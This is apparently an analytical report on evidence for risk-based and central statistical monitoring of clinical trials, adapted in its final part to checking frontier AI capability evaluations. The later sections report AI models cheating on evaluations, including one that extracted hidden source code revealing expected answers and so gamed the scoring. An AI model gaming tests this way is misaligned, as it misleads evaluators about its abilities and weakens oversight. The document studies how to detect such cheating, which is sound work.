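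The software flagged five centres. The fraudulent one had the second-highest score, 4.14. It had reported no minor adverse events, its patients took their tablets with unusual regularity, and their blood pressures and laboratory results varied too little. The centre with the highest score, 5.0, had done nothing wrong, but its patients were older and sicker than those at the other centres. The other three had scores between 1.46 and 1.55. With 60 centres and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three flags, so these three may have been false alarms.

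The team then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database. The software could have flagged the centre in May 1991, with a quarter of its data available and 205 of its patients enrolled. The trial's own staff started a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. The proof came from blood samples, which had drug levels incompatible with the prescribed doses and were mixtures of blood from a few people.

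This is a good result, but a centre with 438 patients provides far more data than most, and the database had already been cleaned, which may have made the fraud easier to find. Most of the team worked for CluePoints, which sells the software. Excluding the centre did not materially change the trial's results, because the fraud affected all the treatment groups equally.

Very little other evidence comes from real fraud. Fronc and colleagues list 13 papers that applied established methods. Seven used data with known fraudulent cases, but four of these modified the data, for example by planting errors. The remaining three covered only two trials with confirmed fraud, ESPS2 and POISE.

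The 2021 review by Cragg and colleagues, *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, collected 30 reports and calculated how well each method separated problem sites from sound ones, where the data allowed it. The results varied widely:

- O'Kelly's method found one of three sites whose data doctors had helped to fabricate, and wrongly flagged one of the 19 others.
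- Knepper and colleagues found six of seven such sites in their best scenario. But even in the scenario with the most reliable flags, only 3 of the 11 flagged sites contained planted data.
- Lindblad and colleagues flagged five of the six sites where government inspectors had found serious problems. Inspectors had visited only 21 of the trial's 413 sites, however, so nobody knows how many problems the method missed at the rest.
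- Pogue and colleagues built a model from the POISE fraud and tried it on another trial, HOPE, which had no known fraud. It wrongly flagged 2 of 180 sites.

Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method for choosing which sites to visit had yet proved reliable enough for wider use. Of the 21 reports that assessed effectiveness, 9 had no information on whether the flagged sites had problems. Only one, TEMPER, was a prospective controlled test of whether triggers identify the right sites to visit. None gave detailed costs for developing and running the central checks, so the savings from fewer visits may be smaller than they look.

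Fronc and colleagues are more favourable and call central statistical monitoring the most efficient way to ensure safety and data quality in trials with many sites. But their review catalogues the many ways statisticians can find unusual sites and leaves the comparison with on-site monitoring to other studies. Cragg and colleagues asked how often the unusual sites were the bad ones, which matters more to a sponsor that wants to stop visiting the other sites.

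Tiikkainen and colleagues tested CTAS more systematically, on 15 completed trials from three companies. They reassigned the patients to sites at random, which removed any real differences between sites, and then planted errors of six kinds at three sites per trial. They compared three ways of scoring the sites:

- A simple comparison of averages found the most errors but raised many false alarms.
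- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, raised almost no false alarms but missed the most errors.
- A mixed-effects model did best overall, though it found fewer than half of the sites with two of the six kinds of error. In one of these, each reading depended on the one before it, and in the other, patients' readings followed an unusual pattern over time.

The false-alarm rates are probably too low, since mixing the patients removed the innocent differences that cause many false alarms. Tiikkainen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the anomalies CTAS finds in practice come from differences in patients or variations the protocol allows.

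### Data quality after a site is flagged

One way to check a flag is to visit the site. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) describes a large international trial in which a senior monitor visited 12 sites with high statistical scores and 9 with low scores that the trial's staff in each country thought might have problems. The monitor found something wrong at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites and at only 2 of the 9 others, so the scores were a better guide than the local staff's suspicions. Most of the findings were minor, though. Cragg and colleagues counted only one site of the 21 with a serious problem. That site had a high score, but one case is too few to show that the scores find serious problems.

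Other studies looked at whether a site's data became more normal after the sponsor investigated. In a 2022 paper on key risk indicators, de Viron and colleagues examined 2,027 signals from 1,676 sites in 212 trials. In 83% of cases, the site's data had moved closer to the trial's average by the time the study team closed the signal. Staff at one site took 32 days to enter data, against an average of 5, and after a monitor spoke to them the delay fell to 4. When the signal was about adverse event reporting, monitors usually couldn't confirm a problem, but most sites reported more events after monitors spoke to them.

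The study had no control group, and some of the sites would have improved anyway. A site whose value is extreme one month, partly by chance, will tend to have a less extreme value later, an effect called regression to the mean. The sample also included only closed signals, and teams often close a signal because the site has improved.

*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) compared sites in trials with and without central monitoring. In 159 trials that used statistical monitoring, scores fell at 83% of the 1,111 sites that the software had flagged and the study team had investigated. In two older trials without central monitoring, scores fell at 24 of the 43 sites (56%) that the software would have flagged.

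The difference is large, but the two groups weren't selected in the same way. The sample from the monitored trials left out sites where the team had dismissed every signal as harmless, for example because the patients were unusually ill. The comparison group included such sites, whose scores tend to stay high. One of the older trials, a neurological study with 60 sites and about 7,000 patients, closely resembles ESPS2. If it is ESPS2, its fraudulent centre, whose score stayed high to the end, would be among those 43 sites. Four of the five authors work for CluePoints, and the fifth holds its stock.

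A lower score also means only that the site has become more like the others, which doesn't always make its data better. In some cases the change was clearly an improvement, as at a skin disease site where an implausibly high rate of response to treatment turned out to be a data-entry error. But a coordinator who hears that her site reports too few adverse events might start recording every headache, which would lower the score without improving the trial's information about safety.

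### Enough sites, prompt data and a visible trace

Statistical comparison requires several sites, and de Viron and colleagues advised in 2021 that a trial should have at least five. Each site also needs enough patients. In the example above, a hospital with 10 patients would be expected to report 3 events, and the probability of it reporting none by chance would be 5%. At the 0.8% threshold, a hospital with fewer than 17 patients could not be flagged even if it reported no events. About a fifth of the sites in the trials that Tiikkainen and colleagues used had fewer than three patients. For such sites, a sponsor has to rely more on medical review and visits.

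The data must also arrive promptly. A hospital that enters its events two months late will look like one that under-reports, and late data will also delay the discovery of real problems. If all the patients have finished by the time the sponsor investigates, retraining the staff can no longer help that trial.

Finally, the error has to leave a trace in the data. Invented data often leave one, because it is hard to imitate how real measurements vary and correlate. But *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient data can be statistically plausible and raise no flag. For example, an investigator who copies a real patient's results and changes them slightly preserves most of the natural pattern.

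It is unclear how common fraud is in clinical trials. De Viron and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, in their experience, overt fraud is rare, while careless or poorly trained staff are common. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient data from 153 trials submitted to them and judged that 26% contained fabricated data. Trials submitted to one journal may differ a great deal from those that companies run for drug applications. But experience with central monitoring can also make fraud look rarer than it is, because it includes only the cases that somebody detected.

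### When every site has the same fault

Tests that compare sites only with one another cannot find a fault that affects every site equally, however much data the sponsor collects. If the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial sends all 25 hospitals devices that read 8 points too high, every hospital's average rises by 8 points and the differences between hospitals stay the same. Software that compared the transcripts of an AI evaluation only with one another would also miss a fault that affected all of them equally.

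The same thing can happen with adverse events. In the worked example, the sponsor treated the average of 0.3 events per patient as normal. If the true rate was 0.9 and a badly worded instruction led every hospital to report only a third of its events, the reported average would also be 0.3. The hospital with 4 events would stand out, but the 19 others would look normal even though each had failed to report about 24 events.

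A fault can escape notice even if it affects only some sites. Suppose the true rate is 0.3, but 8 of the 20 hospitals report only a third of their events. The trial's average falls to 0.22, so the sponsor expects 8.8 events per hospital instead of 12. The probability of 4 or fewer events rises from 0.8% to about 6%, so a typical faulty hospital, with 4 events, is no longer flagged even at a 5% threshold. A mixed-effects model might make this worse by treating the gap between the two groups as normal variation. De Viron and colleagues warned in 2021 that the software may miss a fault once it affects more than about 20% of the data.

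To find a fault shared by every site, the sponsor needs a standard from outside the trial's data. It can compare the rate of serious events with the rate in earlier trials of similar patients, or with a tolerance limit it set beforehand from those trials. This is only a rough check, because the patients may differ from those in the earlier trials. If the sponsor supplies every site with the same blood-pressure device, testing one against an accurate instrument is enough, preferably before shipping the rest.

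## Trials that compared lighter with heavier monitoring

A sponsor that replaces full checking with risk-based monitoring may be relying on three claims: that lighter monitoring leaves no more violations behind, that central data show which sites have serious problems, and that routine visits are unnecessary. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a sponsor might safely halve its visits even if its central data were useless for choosing sites, as long as monitors still went to every site.

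Much of the evidence on centralized monitoring comes from the databases of finished trials. Four studies instead tested monitoring methods prospectively, inside real trials.

| Study | What researchers compared | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Full monitoring and monitoring adapted to the trial's risk class | Patients with a major finding at an independent audit |
| OPTIMON | Full monitoring and monitoring adapted to the study's risk, on a different scale | Patients with a major violation left after monitoring |
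| TEMPER | Visits to sites with warning signs in the central data and visits to similar sites without them | Sites with a new major or critical finding |
| START monitoring substudy | Yearly visits and no routine visits | Patients with a violation that monitoring found |

A major finding is a departure from the protocol or GCP that could affect participants' rights, their safety, or the trial's result. A critical finding is more serious.

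### Finding fewer problems and having fewer

In ADAMON, monitors reported problems in 465 of 755 patients (61.6%) at fully monitored sites and in 287 of 863 (33.3%) at lightly monitored ones. Monitors opened fewer files at the lightly monitored sites, so the lower rate there does not show that those sites were better run. Among the patients they checked in every respect, monitors found problems in 62.0% under full monitoring and 64.1% under lighter monitoring.

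A fair comparison therefore needs someone other than the monitors to check both groups equally thoroughly. Brosteanu and colleagues sent auditors from institutions with no part in the trial. They usually worked in pairs, did not know how the sponsor had monitored the site, and spent about two and a half hours on each patient in both groups. They counted only violations that had not been corrected, so a patient's record passed if, for example, a monitor had already had a missing signature put right. The audit result therefore depends on both how many violations occurred and how many the monitors had corrected.

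### Showing that a method is not worse

ADAMON and OPTIMON were non-inferiority studies, which are designed to show that a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. A small study can easily miss a large difference, so finding no difference isn't enough to show this. Researchers instead set a margin in advance, the greatest worsening they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. The new method counts as non-inferior only if the worst value in that range is better than the margin.

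Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and auditors find violations in exactly 30% of patients in each group. With 100 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points better to 13 points worse, so the study has not shown non-inferiority. With 1,000 patients per group, the interval runs about 4 points each way, which is within the margin, so the study has shown non-inferiority. Monitoring studies need more patients than this calculation suggests, because staff at one site tend to repeat the same mistakes.

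ADAMON measured differences on the logit scale. If a proportion p of patients have a finding, the logit is

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds. The scale is useful for combining trials with very different rates of violations, since an increase of 5 points means much more in a trial that starts at 5% than in one that starts at 50%. Adding 0.60 to the logit multiplies the odds by e^0.60, or 1.82.

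### Violations left after lighter monitoring

ADAMON randomized 213 sites in 11 academic trials, 104 to full monitoring and 109 to the lighter scheme for trials of low or intermediate risk. The trials covered conditions as different as lymphoma, wrist fractures and early Parkinson's disease. Brosteanu and colleagues randomized whole sites because a monitor who retrains the staff affects every patient at the site. Some sites never enrolled anyone, and the auditors left out 29 sites with fewer than three patients because they lacked the money and time to audit them. They audited 1,618 patients at 156 sites.

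There were 2,456 major findings in 996 patients, or 61.6% of patients. The rate was 64.2% under full monitoring and 59.2% under lighter monitoring, but comparing these overall rates is misleading, partly because one trial with few findings supplied twice as many patients to the lighter group as to the full group. Within trials, the estimated effect of lighter monitoring was −0.04 on the logit scale, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Lighter monitoring was non-inferior because the whole interval was below the margin of 0.60.

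The table translates the result into percentages. What it means in points depends on how common major findings are under full monitoring.

| Patients with a major finding under full monitoring | Best estimate under lighter monitoring | Worst value in the 95% interval | Most that the margin would have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 25.8% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 58.2% | 64.6% |
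| 64% | 63.1% | 71.2% | 76.4% |

When Brosteanu and colleagues set the margin, they expected a rate of about 7%, at which the margin allowed an increase of 5 points. At the rates they found, the same margin allowed an increase of 12 to 15 points, which many sponsors would consider too much. The conclusion doesn't depend on the margin being this wide, because the interval ended well short of it. Full monitoring could have lowered the rate by at most 8.2 points.

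Whether 8 points matters depends on what the violations were. Of the 292 findings about consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had entered a trial without knowing it. Of the 758 findings about treatment, 393 arose because staff ignored a rule for changing the treatment or didn't do the test needed to apply it in time. Brosteanu and colleagues blamed much of this on protocols that were needlessly complex, ambiguous or at odds with local practice. If they are right, ADAMON may have found no difference because neither full nor lighter monitoring can fix a bad protocol.

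The outcome was also rather insensitive, because a patient with one undated signature counted the same as a patient with violations of every kind. In one trial, all but one of the 68 audited patients had a major finding, so its results couldn't show any effect of monitoring. However, when the researchers analysed consent, eligibility, treatment, endpoints and adverse event reporting separately, they found no significant difference for any of these.

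ADAMON excluded high-risk trials because the scheme requires nearly full monitoring for them. Its result therefore does not support cutting checks in trials of a new compound in seriously ill patients.

There was also no sign that either kind of monitoring prevented violations. If visits had trained the staff, patients who joined a site later should have had fewer findings than those who joined earlier, but they did not consistently have fewer. ADAMON had no unmonitored group, so monitoring may still have prevented some violations from the start. In some trials the sponsor reacted weakly to what the monitors reported, and systematic problems continued.

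For consent, the researchers could compare the monitors' reports with the audit for each patient. Of the 432 problems that monitors had found, 298 were absent from the audit, which suggests that follow-up had corrected many of them. The proportion absent was 65.5% under full monitoring and 73.8% under lighter monitoring, so checking every patient did not make monitors noticeably better at getting errors corrected. Auditors also found a problem in 7.8% of the patients whose consent the monitors had passed.

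OPTIMON had a less favourable result. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) reprints in full Cochrane's 2021 review of monitoring strategies, of which Klatte was first author. At the time of the review, OPTIMON's team had presented its results at a conference but had not published a full report. The team had randomized 83 sites in 22 French-led and international studies, 15 of them randomized trials. Like ADAMON, OPTIMON excluded the highest risk class.

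After monitoring, 40% of patients under the lighter scheme still had a major violation, compared with 34% under full monitoring. The adjusted relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. That limit exceeded the 11% non-inferiority margin, so OPTIMON did not show that lighter monitoring was non-inferior.

The analysis covered only 759 patients at 68 sites, while a copy of the study's registry entry, Veeva's *optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, lists a planned enrolment of 1,800. With so few patients, the data are compatible with either no difference or a fairly large one, so they don't show that lighter monitoring was worse.

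*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials*, a later comparison, measured data errors instead of violations. Researchers verified data from four large randomized trials after they had ended, and found errors in 0.40% of data fields under risk-based monitoring and 0.37% under classic monitoring. But they compared data from different trials, whose sites may have differed in other ways, and the error rate doesn't show whether any events were never entered.

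There is fairly good evidence that lighter monitoring leaves no more violations than heavier monitoring in academic trials of low or intermediate risk. This evidence depends heavily on ADAMON, and it applies only if monitors still visit sites, check the key data and return more often to sites with problems.

### Choosing sites from central data

Testing whether central data pick out the bad sites requires also visiting sites that look good. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) did this for three large cancer trials run by a unit at University College London, in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. The trials already used triggers, such as a site returning less than 80% of its forms or leaving most of its data queries open for over three months. Staff could also add a trigger for a general concern about a site.

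For each site chosen for a visit because of its triggers, a program proposed a control site from the same trial that had a similar number of patients, had been enrolling for a similar time, and had as low a trigger score as possible. Monitors then made the same planned checks at both sites, usually within four weeks of each other. They visited 42 pairs from 2013 to 2016. The average trigger score was 4.0 at the triggered sites and 0.8 at the controls.

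| Sites with at least one new finding | Triggered | Untriggered | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Major or critical, without re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Major or critical, without any consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
| Critical | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The triggers failed on the main measure. They did better when the analysis left out re-consent, in which patients already in a trial sign a new form because the information about it has changed. Most of these changes concerned minor side effects, and a letter might have been enough. Apart from re-consent, nine untriggered sites had no serious findings, compared with one triggered site. A committee that didn't know which visits had been triggered recommended this second analysis before anyone analysed the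 data, so it is more credible than one chosen afterwards to improve the result.

Even in that analysis, 25 of the 42 untriggered sites had major or critical findings. Monitors who visited only the triggered site in each pair would have found 36 of the 61 sites with such findings (59%), compared with about half if they had chosen one site from each pair at random.

The individual triggers did not predict monitors' findings well either. Only three had even a modest association with them: slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and the staff's general concern. High recruitment and missing forms, both common triggers in practice, had no clear predictive value. The trigger for very high or low rates of serious adverse events was set off too rarely for Stenning and colleagues to judge it.

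Who did the work at a site may be more informative about what monitors will find. According to Klatte, monitors reported major or critical findings, excluding those about re-consent, at 94% of sites where the research nurse had fewer than three roles in the trial, compared with 48% of sites where the nurse had six. An experienced nurse who handles most of a trial may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers looked at many possible predictors, so this one needs confirming in other trials.

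The monitors knew which sites were triggered, and they checked more consent forms at those sites (a median of 44 against 35). Both facts would tend to make the triggers look better than they were. But TEMPER tested simple thresholds that the trials were using, not the statistical comparison of all the data described in the previous section. The statistical scores that Knott and colleagues tested separated the sites better, though most of the findings in that study were minor.

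Central data therefore seem to help a sponsor decide where to go first. They don't yet justify treating an unflagged site as sound.

### Doing without routine visits

The START trial compared early and later treatment of HIV, and its monitoring substudy included 4,371 adults at 196 sites in 34 countries. At every site, local staff checked regulatory files, source data and the handling of the study drugs twice a year, while statisticians monitored the central data continuously. The researchers randomized the sites to have either these checks alone or these checks plus a yearly monitoring visit. They still allowed visits for a specific reason, and made four to sites in the group with yearly visits and six to sites in the other group.

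According to Klatte, monitoring found a major or critical violation in 6.4% of participants at sites with yearly visits and 3.8% at sites without them (odds ratio 1.7, 95% interval 1.1 to 2.7). No independent auditor examined both groups afterwards, so the study can't show whether the sites without yearly visits had more violations or only more undetected ones. If both groups had similar violation rates, monitoring without yearly visits missed about 40% of what monitoring with them found.

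The monitors found nothing on their visits that was serious for the trial. They discovered no altered data or fraud, and follow-up of the consent problems found no participant who had not properly consented. The most common consent problem was a missing signature page from the latest form. Sites recorded consent so inconsistently that the researchers had to change how they counted consent violations before assessing the outcome. Yearly visits also made little difference to how many participants dropped out of follow-up, with 7.1% lost at the visited sites and 8.6% at the others.

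The visits took 16,599 hours of work, which cost $1,244,925 at $75 an hour. International travel added $790,467, for a total of $2,035,392. The published percentages imply that the visited sites had about 2,100 participants. Monitoring found violations in an extra 2.6% of them, or about 55 people, so the sponsor paid roughly $37,000 for each additional participant.

Another study that Klatte describes tested leaving out only the visit that opens a site. It randomized 135 French centres in a large cancer trial to receive an opening visit or to receive one only if they asked. The visited group enrolled 302 patients and the other group 271, a difference that was not significant. The sponsor ended the study early because it preferred to send its monitors to centres with known problems.

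*Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2020) reviewed all 312 major and critical findings from TEMPER. Three researchers assessed whether the trials unit could have prevented each finding or detected it without a visit. They proposed 56 central processes and asked trial staff whether these were feasible. They concluded that 306 of the findings (98%) were theoretically preventable or detectable without a visit.

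Some remedies are simple. A site log of which patients had signed the updated consent form could have addressed 163 of the findings. Other remedies would cost more, such as checking a copy of every consent form before randomization. Only 19% of the people contacted answered the survey, and they gave opinions about processes that most trials had not tried in combination. Cragg and colleagues call the 98% a best case.

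In START, hospital staff at every site still compared the data with patients' files, so the trial does not show that a sponsor can rely on its database alone. E6(R3) allows centralized monitoring without any site monitoring if the trial's risks permit, but none of these studies tested that. Brosteanu and colleagues state that ADAMON did not show that sponsors can safely omit visits. The evidence for dropping routine visits therefore comes mainly from one trial, START, which was well organized and had trained local checkers, and whose sponsor accepted that it would find fewer violations.

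### Cochrane's pooled estimates

Cochrane searched for prospective comparisons up to March 2021 and found eight studies. The table gives Cochrane's ratings of how certain the evidence is, on a scale from very low to high. Two others among the eight studies compared methods of source data verification.

| Comparison | Studies | Result (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with major or critical violations left, risk-based against full monitoring | 2 | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.81 to 1.33) | Moderate |
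| Sites with major or critical findings, triggered against untriggered | 2 | Risk ratio 1.83 (0.51 to 6.55) | Low |
| Patients in whom monitoring found violations, with against without yearly visits | 1 | Odds ratio 1.7 (1.1 to 2.7) | Moderate |
| Recruitment and follow-up, with against without a routine opening visit | 1 | No clear difference | Very low |

A ratio above 1 counts against lighter monitoring in the first row, but in the second row it is the result a sponsor would want, because it means the triggers led monitors to worse sites.

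The ratio of 1.03 combines ADAMON and OPTIMON, and its upper limit of 1.33 does not rule out real harm. If 34% of patients have a violation under full monitoring, as in OPTIMON, the limit corresponds to about 45% under lighter monitoring. The Cochrane review concludes in its summary, with moderate certainty, that risk-based monitoring is "not inferior", but its full text says that more studies would be needed to show this formally. The full text's more cautious wording fits the numbers better. Some of the review team came from the Basel unit, which itself uses a risk-based scheme.

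The ratio of 1.83 for triggered visits is harder to interpret because it averages ratios of about 1.1 in TEMPER and 4.1 in Knott and colleagues' study, which differed in their triggers and findings. The review also counts 11 of Knott and colleagues' 12 high-scoring sites as having major or critical findings, although it describes the findings at 10 of them as minor signs of "sloppy practice". The pooled ratio probably exaggerates how well triggers find serious problems.

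Cochrane's plain-language summary puts the resources for full monitoring at three to five times those for lighter monitoring, while the abstract says "up to a factor of 3.4". The full text shows where the numbers come from:

| Measure | Full monitoring as a multiple of lighter monitoring |
|---|---|
| ADAMON, visits per patient | 2.1 (1.8 in intermediate-risk trials, 3.5 in low-risk trials) |
| ADAMON, monitors' time on site | 2.7 (2.1 in intermediate-risk trials, 5.2 in low-risk trials) |
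| OPTIMON, travel costs | 2.7 |
| OPTIMON, travel and monitors' costs | 3.4 |

The abstract's figure is OPTIMON's cost ratio, and the "five" in the summary seems to refer to time on site in ADAMON's low-risk trials. Overall, full monitoring used roughly two to three and a half times as many resources as lighter monitoring. None of these figures includes the extra work for central staff, which can be considerable. In the MONITORING study, which limited source data verification to key data, the additional queries cost more than was saved on monitors.

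*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* is more positive about central statistical monitoring, stating that it "has been shown to improve multiple indicators of data quality". None of the randomized comparisons above tested this claim, and the studies by de Viron and colleagues did not randomize sites.

### Where full monitoring seemed to do better

More checking may have helped with two kinds of error that the averages don't show. One is failure to report serious adverse events. In ADAMON, about 18% of patients in each group had a finding about adverse event reporting, but this figure counts late and missing reports alike. Among events reported late or not at all, 23 of 128 (18%) were unreported at fully monitored sites, compared with 50 of 162 (31%) at lightly monitored sites.

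That is about 3 unreported events per 100 audited patients under full monitoring and nearly 6 under lighter monitoring. The gap probably arose because monitors who read every file found events that the site had missed and had them reported late. A late report still lets the sponsor count the event and warn other sites. The comparison is exploratory and doesn't adjust for differences between trials and sites, so the true gap may be smaller or larger. In START, monitoring also found more problems with the reporting of serious adverse events at the sites with yearly visits (odds ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.1 to 3.7).

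The other kind of error concerns eligibility. In OPTIMON, 12% of patients under lighter monitoring had a major eligibility violation, against 6% under full monitoring. In START, monitoring found 12 participants with eligibility violations at the visited sites and one at the others, although local staff had been the first to notice 38% of them. ADAMON found no such difference. Its auditors identified serious eligibility problems in 19.1% of patients under lighter monitoring and 22.0% under full monitoring.

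A sponsor that samples files will probably find fewer errors of either kind, but it can compensate by checking earlier. OPTIMON's lighter scheme did this for consent by having staff check a specially designed consent form remotely. Major consent violations affected 7% of patients under this scheme, compared with 10% under full monitoring, where monitors checked the forms on their visits. Klatte and her co-authors suggest a similar remote check of eligibility before randomization.

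The plan for the imaginary blood-pressure trial already has such a check for potassium. The plan protects less well against unreported hospital stays, because monitors read only four of the 20 files at each hospital. The sponsor could improve this by having the nurse ask every patient about hospital stays at each visit and record the answer, even if it is no. A missing answer would then show up in the central data.

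## What a risk-based scheme for frontier AI evaluations would look like

Nobody seems to have published a GCP-style scheme for checking frontier evaluations in general, so the one below is new. It combines the steps of E6(R3) with current advice on testing AI models. The closest existing proposal, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), has 33 guidelines that draw partly on clinical research, but they apply only to experiments that compare people working with and without AI. FDA's published principles call for risk-based quality management of AI throughout its life cycle, but they cover only AI used in drug development.

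In an imaginary example, a developer wants to know how well its new model can break into computers. Its evaluation team gives the model 100 capture-the-flag tasks and runs each one 20 times, producing 2,000 transcripts. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 40% of runs. The model succeeds in 720 runs, or 36%.

### Matching the parts of a trial

| In a trial | In the evaluation | Where the match is poor |
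|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | A regulator decides whether to approve a drug, but the developer usually decides on release itself |
| Site | Evaluation team or contractor | There may be only one, or several that run different tests |
| Treatment | Model | The developer can change it overnight |
| Patient's visit | One run of one task | The team can repeat a run cheaply |
| Source record | Transcript | The model writes much of it |
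| Database entry | Reported score | A program usually produces it, so copying errors are rare |
| Monitor | Reviewer from outside the evaluation team | The reviewer can open every record without travelling |

Centralized monitoring is the hardest part to carry over to AI evaluations. A trial sponsor can compare 25 hospitals that follow one protocol, but an evaluation run by a single team has no other sites to compare. The reviewer can compare tasks and runs instead. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut, and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.

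Errors can also distort the result more than in a randomized trial, because the imaginary evaluation has no control group to cancel out random errors. Every wrongly scored run moves the result directly. The errors are not always random, either, since a model may look for a flaw in the scoring program, whereas patients in a trial seldom try to distort their own measurements.

A drug company usually gains if its trial overestimates the drug's effect, while an AI developer testing its model for dangerous abilities may gain if the score is too low. If reviewers look only for successes that the model achieved by cheating, every correction lowers the score and makes the model look safer. Reviewers should therefore also look for failures caused by a broken tool or a bad grader.

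When an outside body tests the model, it is both sponsor and site, and the developer is more like a drug company that supplies its product for a university's trial.

### Six critical factors

The result of the imaginary evaluation depends on six factors:

| Critical factor | Example of a fault | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Right model version | The team tests an earlier version than the one the developer releases | Compare the model's identifier in every run |
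| Adequate elicitation | The software drops earlier steps from the model's memory | Rerun some failures with better tools and a larger budget |
| Valid grading | The model gets credit for exploiting the scoring program | Have people review both successes and failures |
| Uncontaminated tasks | The answers were in the model's training data | Write new tasks and keep them private |
| Secure isolation | The model reaches a computer outside the test | Check the network log of every run |
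| Honest reporting | The report leaves out a test with a worrying result | Compare the report with the plan and the full list of runs |

The priorities depend on what the developer wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how it compares with another model, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models, even if neither performs at its best. The imaginary evaluation is meant to support a claim about what the model can do, so the team should use the strongest setup that a capable attacker would plausibly have.

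Transcripts sometimes show why elicitation was weak. In one analysis, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several agents (models that use tools over many steps) often gave up on difficult tasks. About 30% of their messages included some version of the statement that the task was impossible with the available information. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

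Error messages can reveal a missing tool. In an older example from Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, adding software packages that GPT-4o had tried to use raised its success rate on the InterCode benchmark from 68.6% to 78%.

If the transcripts show no cause, the team can test the setup by changing it. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and OpenAI recommends reporting the score as a lower bound in such cases. OpenAI also wants evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own product. That is reasonable if most users work in Codex, but an outside evaluator should make the choice independently.

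In the imaginary evaluation, the team could rerun 50 of the 1,280 failures with ten times the budget. Some would succeed on a second attempt even with the old budget, so the team should also rerun the same 50 tasks with that budget. If the larger budget produces five more successes than the old one, about 10% of all the failures may be due to the budget. Counting those as successes would raise the overall score from 36% to about 42%, which is above the threshold.

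### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier models, reports a case in which one critical factor decided a result. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

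| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

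All three figures come from the same transcripts, so comparing each score with its transcript would not show which is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The choice is harder in a hacking test, because finding an unintended way in may be part of the ability the test is meant to measure. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

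Writing the rule down before the test prevents the team from choosing the figure it likes best, but doesn't make the resulting figure correct, so the team should also calculate the result under the other rules. Suppose reviewers find that 100 of the 720 successes in the imaginary evaluation involved cheating. The score is 31% if these count as failures, 33% if the team leaves them out and 36% if they count as successes, all below the 40% threshold. If the model had succeeded in 860 runs, with 100 still involving cheating, the three scores would be 38%, 40% and 43%, and whether the model needed stronger safeguards would depend on the rule.

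METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's post. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions in response to the review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. It therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Reading every transcript would not have removed this weakness, because it comes from the agreement between the two organizations.

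### How many transcripts to read

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 transcripts, or 1%, contain a fault. If a reviewer reads 300 at random, each faulty transcript has an 85% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.85²⁰, or 4%, so the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

| Transcripts read | Chance of including a fault if 1 is faulty | If 5 are faulty | If 20 are faulty |
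|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 300 | 15% | 56% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,900 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

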